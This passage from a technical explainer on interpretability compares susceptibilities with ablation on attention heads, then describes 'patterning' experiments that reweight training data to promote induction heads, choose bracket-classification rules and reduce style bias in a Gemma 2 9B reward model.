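The peak for head 1:3 shows that ablation is not a single standard against which to judge the refined LLC.

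Ablating one head at a time can also miss heads that replace one another. If removing either of two heads alone raises the loss by 0.01 but removing both raises it by 0.5, the separate results make both look unimportant. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), found a group of three such backup heads. Suspected specialists also need testing, because two heads that the researchers expected to specialize in particular kinds of sycophancy had almost no effect when removed. Of 96 heads, 26 were selective for one kind, affecting it at least 1.5 times as much as the other two, and none was selective for either of those.

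### When susceptibilities and ablation disagree

Baker and colleagues compared per-token susceptibilities with the effect of zero ablation on the loss for the same tokens. They took the very small correlation as a sign that susceptibilities contain information that ablation does not. But noise would also have a near-zero correlation with ablation, and so would a reliable measurement of something irrelevant to the head.

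The result is consistent with the close match between refined LLCs and resampling ablation. Those two measures rank whole heads similarly when averaged over many tokens, whereas Baker and colleagues compared different tokens for the same head.

Two valid measurements can also be nearly uncorrelated. Zero ablation is equivalent to one large change in the weights, which sets the head's output matrix to zero. A susceptibility summarizes many small changes. In a one-weight model, let the ablation move the weight by $d$, and let a token's loss have slope $s$ and curvature $c$. Ablation changes that loss by

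$$sd+\tfrac12cd^2,$$

while the head's own contribution to the susceptibility depends only on $c$, because the training loss has no slope. If $d=0.1$ and the slopes and curvatures vary independently across tokens with standard deviations of 3 and 10, the correlation between the two measurements has a size of only 0.16.

Several checks would help to explain the low correlation:

1. Rerun the sampler with new noise and correlate the two sets of susceptibilities. If this correlation is $r$, noise shrinks any correlation with ablation by a factor of $\sqrt r$. With $r=0.04$, even a perfect relationship would show up as 0.2.
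2. Recompute the values from the draws in which only the head moves. This removes the contribution from the rest of the network.
3. Repeat the comparison with mean and resampling ablation, and with groups of heads. Baker and colleagues note that later layers can compensate for a missing head, which hides its effect.
4. Pick tokens on which the methods disagree and use them to predict the result of a new experiment. For example, train one copy of the model with extra weight on tokens that have strong susceptibilities but small ablation effects, and another with extra weight on the reverse kind, then compare how the head changes.

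The first three checks can rule out noise and mismatched methods, but only the last can show that the extra information is useful. So far, the best evidence that susceptibilities are more than noise is that their second principal component picks out the induction circuit. This evidence concerns a pattern across heads and many tokens, so it does not validate the value for any single token.

### Repeating the measurement on new models

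Only new training runs can show whether a result is peculiar to one model, because new chains test the sampler and new texts test the probe set. Wang and colleagues trained three more models with different random seeds. Each had one current-token head, at least one previous-token head and at least one induction head, and the rest appeared to be multigram heads. In some runs, the whole model's LLC lacked the fall that marks the third stage of the original run, but the refined LLCs of the multigram heads always began to fall after the second stage.

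To compare how the heads developed, Wang and colleagues grouped the original heads by the shapes of their refined LLC curves on the Pile and on GitHub code, then assigned the new models' heads to those groups. Most heads fell into the group that matched their role, but one previous-token head fell into the current-token group, and in another run the current-token head did not stand out from the rest.

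This is good evidence that heads with similar roles develop in similar ways. It is much weaker evidence for the split between 1:6 and 1:7, because only one of the three new models had the two induction heads that such a split requires.

The induction component of the susceptibilities replicated better, recurring in all four of Baker and colleagues' models. But the models with new seeds were trained on the same data, so the replication doesn't show which part of that data produces the pattern.

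### Retraining on changed data

The strongest test of a causal claim is to change the data, train new models and see whether the predicted change occurs. George Wang and Daniel Murfet ran a simple version of this test in *Patterning* (January 2026). They replaced runs of spaces in the training text with single spaces, and the fin of space tokens no longer formed coherently. When they instead turned half of the closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50, a similar fin of brackets appeared.

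They chose those edits by hand. The main method, patterning, uses susceptibilities to choose the data:

1. Train a model and choose the observables to change, such as the loss on several benchmarks.
2. Estimate the response matrix $\chi$. Here each row is an observable and each column is a training item. A positive entry means that more weight on the item would raise the observable.
3. Write down the desired change in each observable as a target, $d\mu$.
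4. Find the smallest change in the data that should produce the target. To first order, a change $dq$ in the data changes the observables by $n\beta\chi\,dq$, so the solution is
$$dq=\frac1{n\beta}\chi^\dagger d\mu,$$
where $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that also works when a matrix isn't square.
5. Turn the solution into a weight for each training item,
$$\rho_j=1+\alpha(\chi^\dagger d\mu)_j,$$
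where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention.
6. Train a new model with these weights and measure the result.

A constructed example with two observables and three training items shows what the pseudo-inverse does. Let

$$\chi=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad d\mu=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The solution is $\chi^\dagger d\mu=(1,-1,0)$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the weights are 1.5, 0.5 and 1. The third item keeps its weight because it moves both observables by the same amount, and the target is to move them apart.

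The inversion also magnifies errors. If the data affects some combination of observables only weakly, moving that combination requires a large change to the data, and a small error in the estimated response can make the calculated change far too large or too small.

#### Promoting and suppressing induction heads

The first main experiment in *Patterning* targeted the second principal component of the heads' responses in the 3-million-weight model. Tokens with strongly negative scores on this component are mostly repeated sequences. The experiment multiplied the weight of these tokens by 0, 2 or 4, while a control group kept the normal weight. Each condition had four trained models.

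With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form earlier and match repeated text more strongly. Models in the control group usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

This is strong evidence that the selected tokens help cause induction heads. It is a weaker test of susceptibilities, because a simple rule that finds repeated sequences might have selected many of the same tokens. The paper reports no comparison with such a rule or with random reweighting. Suppressing these tokens also altered the responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and raised the loss on the original data. Computing the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the model once.

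#### Choosing between two rules for brackets

The second experiment used small transformers that classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". A model could therefore classify every training example correctly by checking the nesting or by only counting the brackets. Testing the model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, since it will reject them if it checks nesting and accept them if it only counts.

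According to singular learning theory, when two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the simpler one, meaning the one with the lower LLC. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 in the LLC favours the simpler solution by a factor of about 450, ignoring smaller terms. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one solution relative to the other. Their approach assumes that ordinary training tends to find the solutions the posterior favours, which remains a hypothesis.

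They measured susceptibilities on 1,024 training examples, compared the three models closest to each rule, and found two useful kinds of string. "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. In "almost equal" strings, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, and the closing brackets tend to run ahead. Wang and Murfet added many copies of one kind or the other to the data and trained 100 models on each version:

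| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

All 100 models trained with extra almost-nested strings learned to count. The almost-equal strings moved the average in the opposite direction, as predicted. These opposite shifts are hard to explain as a general effect of disturbing the data.

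The results only partly matched the predicted mechanism. As intended, the almost-nested strings raised the LLC of the nesting solutions and barely changed that of the counting solutions. The almost-equal strings were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting solutions, but they lowered the LLC of both kinds, and lowered it more for nesting. The difference between the two kinds still moved in the right direction, so the intervention worked, but not for the reason behind its design.

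### Reducing style bias in a reward model

In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied patterning to a much larger model, the reward model mentioned earlier, which they built on Gemma 2 9B. Reward models often favour long answers, partly because the longer response is more often the preferred one in the training data.

RM-Bench measures this bias using three versions of each response: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting. The better response has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the same style as the worse response in Normal, and the less elaborate style in Hard. A model that rewards elaborate style will therefore often choose wrongly in Hard.

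The first target had three observables, the losses on these splits. The aim was to raise the Easy loss and lower the other two, with most of the reduction on Hard. The team estimated how each training pair affected the three losses and computed a weight for it. About 5% of the weights were negative, which ordinary training can't use directly, so the team swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs and made the weights positive. They then trained five models with different seeds. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, including a second target discussed below:

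| Benchmark | Original data | Three observables | Fifteen observables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three observables, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard (standard error 1.2 points) and fell by 14.0 on Easy. The gap between the splits shrank from 45 points to 17, a large reduction in style bias. But the model did not become better at judging content. Accuracy fell slightly on Normal, which is the fairest test of this because the styles match.

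#### What the three splits hid

The overall figures concealed very different changes in the five kinds of question that RM-Bench contains. The next table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Kind of question | Easy, three observables | Hard, three observables | Easy, fifteen observables | Hard, fifteen observables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −25.0 | +36.0 | −2.0 | +12.1 |
| Code | +0.2 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
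| Mathematics | −11.4 | +13.7 | −17.2 | +22.7 |
| Requests to refuse | −6.3 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Alarming but harmless requests | −44.1 | +14.2 | −1.7 | +9.8 |

The average gain on Hard came mostly from chat and mathematics, and code hardly changed. Accuracy fell most on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where a good reward model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. Accuracy on these requests fell by 44.1 points on Easy and by 16.8 even on Normal. They count for only about 9% of the overall score, so the drop on Easy lowered the Easy average by just 4 points.

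The target was a higher Easy loss, regardless of which questions accounted for the increase. This single loss averages over groups of questions that some training pairs affect very differently. Pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter style bias, had an average susceptibility of 0.049 for the Easy loss on alarming but harmless requests, but only 0.003 for mathematics and −0.003 for code.

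Wang, Donoway and Murfet suspected training pairs with the same form as the damaged questions, in which a long, helpful answer is preferred to a short refusal. They found 2,112 pairs in which only the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred response was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.270, compared with 0.966 for all pairs, and 27% had their labels swapped, so the new model was learning to prefer some refusals over helpful answers. Length explained only part of the low weights, since other pairs with a similar difference in length averaged 0.560.

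To test this explanation, the team reset the weights of those 2,112 training pairs to 1 and trained five more models. This ablates part of the data intervention, not part of the network. The drop in accuracy on alarming but harmless requests shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points on Easy and from 16.8 to 4.5 on Normal, while the overall gain on Hard remained, at 14.6 points. Less than 3% of the training pairs therefore caused about 70% of that drop, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

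#### A more detailed target

The second target used fifteen observables, one for each combination of split and kind of question. For every kind, it specified a higher Easy loss, an unchanged Normal loss and a lower Hard loss. This nearly eliminated the damage on alarming but harmless requests and raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. The gain on Hard was smaller, at 10.2 points, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

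RewardBench 2 is a useful check because RM-Bench supplied both the targets and most of the evaluation. RewardBench 2 is not fully independent, though, since the team also consulted it when choosing the targets. The larger fall may have occurred because the detailed target gave low weight to many pairs from the magpie_ultra dataset. On average, these pairs lowered 13 of the 15 losses, but they tended to help Easy more than Hard, so removing the bias can also mean losing useful training data.

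#### Using the same weights for other models

The team reused the weights from the 9B model to train three other models, without computing new susceptibilities. With the three-observable weights, accuracy on Hard rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 (standard error 1.6) for Llama 3.1 8B. With the detailed weights, the gains were 8.3, 6.7 and 1.9 points, respectively. The measured responses therefore seem to reflect something about the data that matters across the Gemma family, but much less for a model with a different architecture and training history.

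### What successful steering supports

These experiments show that susceptibilities can identify training data that changes a model in a chosen direction. This is better evidence than a match with known heads, because the prediction came before the new models existed and could have failed. But it is much stronger evidence for how the observables respond than for which components produce those responses.

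Neither the reward-model study nor the bracket experiment measured separate components. Many different internal arrangements could produce the same response matrix, and the method would select the same data for all of them. The weights also worked in Gemma models of other sizes, with different numbers of layers and heads, which suggests that their success doesn't depend on one particular arrangement. The almost-equal strings steered training successfully even though one of the predictions behind them was wrong, so successful steering doesn't show that the predictions behind it are correct.

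The steering results also test the direction of the predicted change more than its size. In the reward-model study, the linear theory called for changes about as large as the losses, which is far too large for a linear approximation to be reliable. Wang, Donoway and Murfet acknowledge this and treat the usefulness of the direction as an empirical finding.

Simpler methods might find a similar direction. The team tried weights based only on the difference in length, scaled to match the patterning weights. In a single run, this raised accuracy on Hard by 30.0 points but lowered it by 41.3 on Easy and 9.4 on RewardBench 2. Patterning was clearly more selective, although a better-tuned length rule might have done less damage. A stronger baseline would use the dot product between the gradients of each training loss and each benchmark loss. At the study's settings, $n\beta=300$ and $\gamma=50{,}000$,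 the localization penalty outweighs the data in every direction with curvature below about 167. In those directions, the covariance comes largely from that dot product, so sampling may add little. Another control would randomly shuffle the patterning weights among the pairs, which would preserve the number of swapped labels.

To test specialization by retraining, an investigator would have to predict a change in a component. For head 1:6, the test proposed earlier was to train models without code. That test would need two comparison groups, one trained on the original data and one trained with code but with most repeated punctuation removed from all the training text. Each group would need enough runs to estimate how often two induction heads form, and the investigator would have to identify the heads by behaviour before measuring their response to code. If a punctuation specialist still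 formed without code but rarely without repeated punctuation, the cause would be the repeated punctuation. If it disappeared only when code was missing, the claim that code shaped the head would be much stronger.
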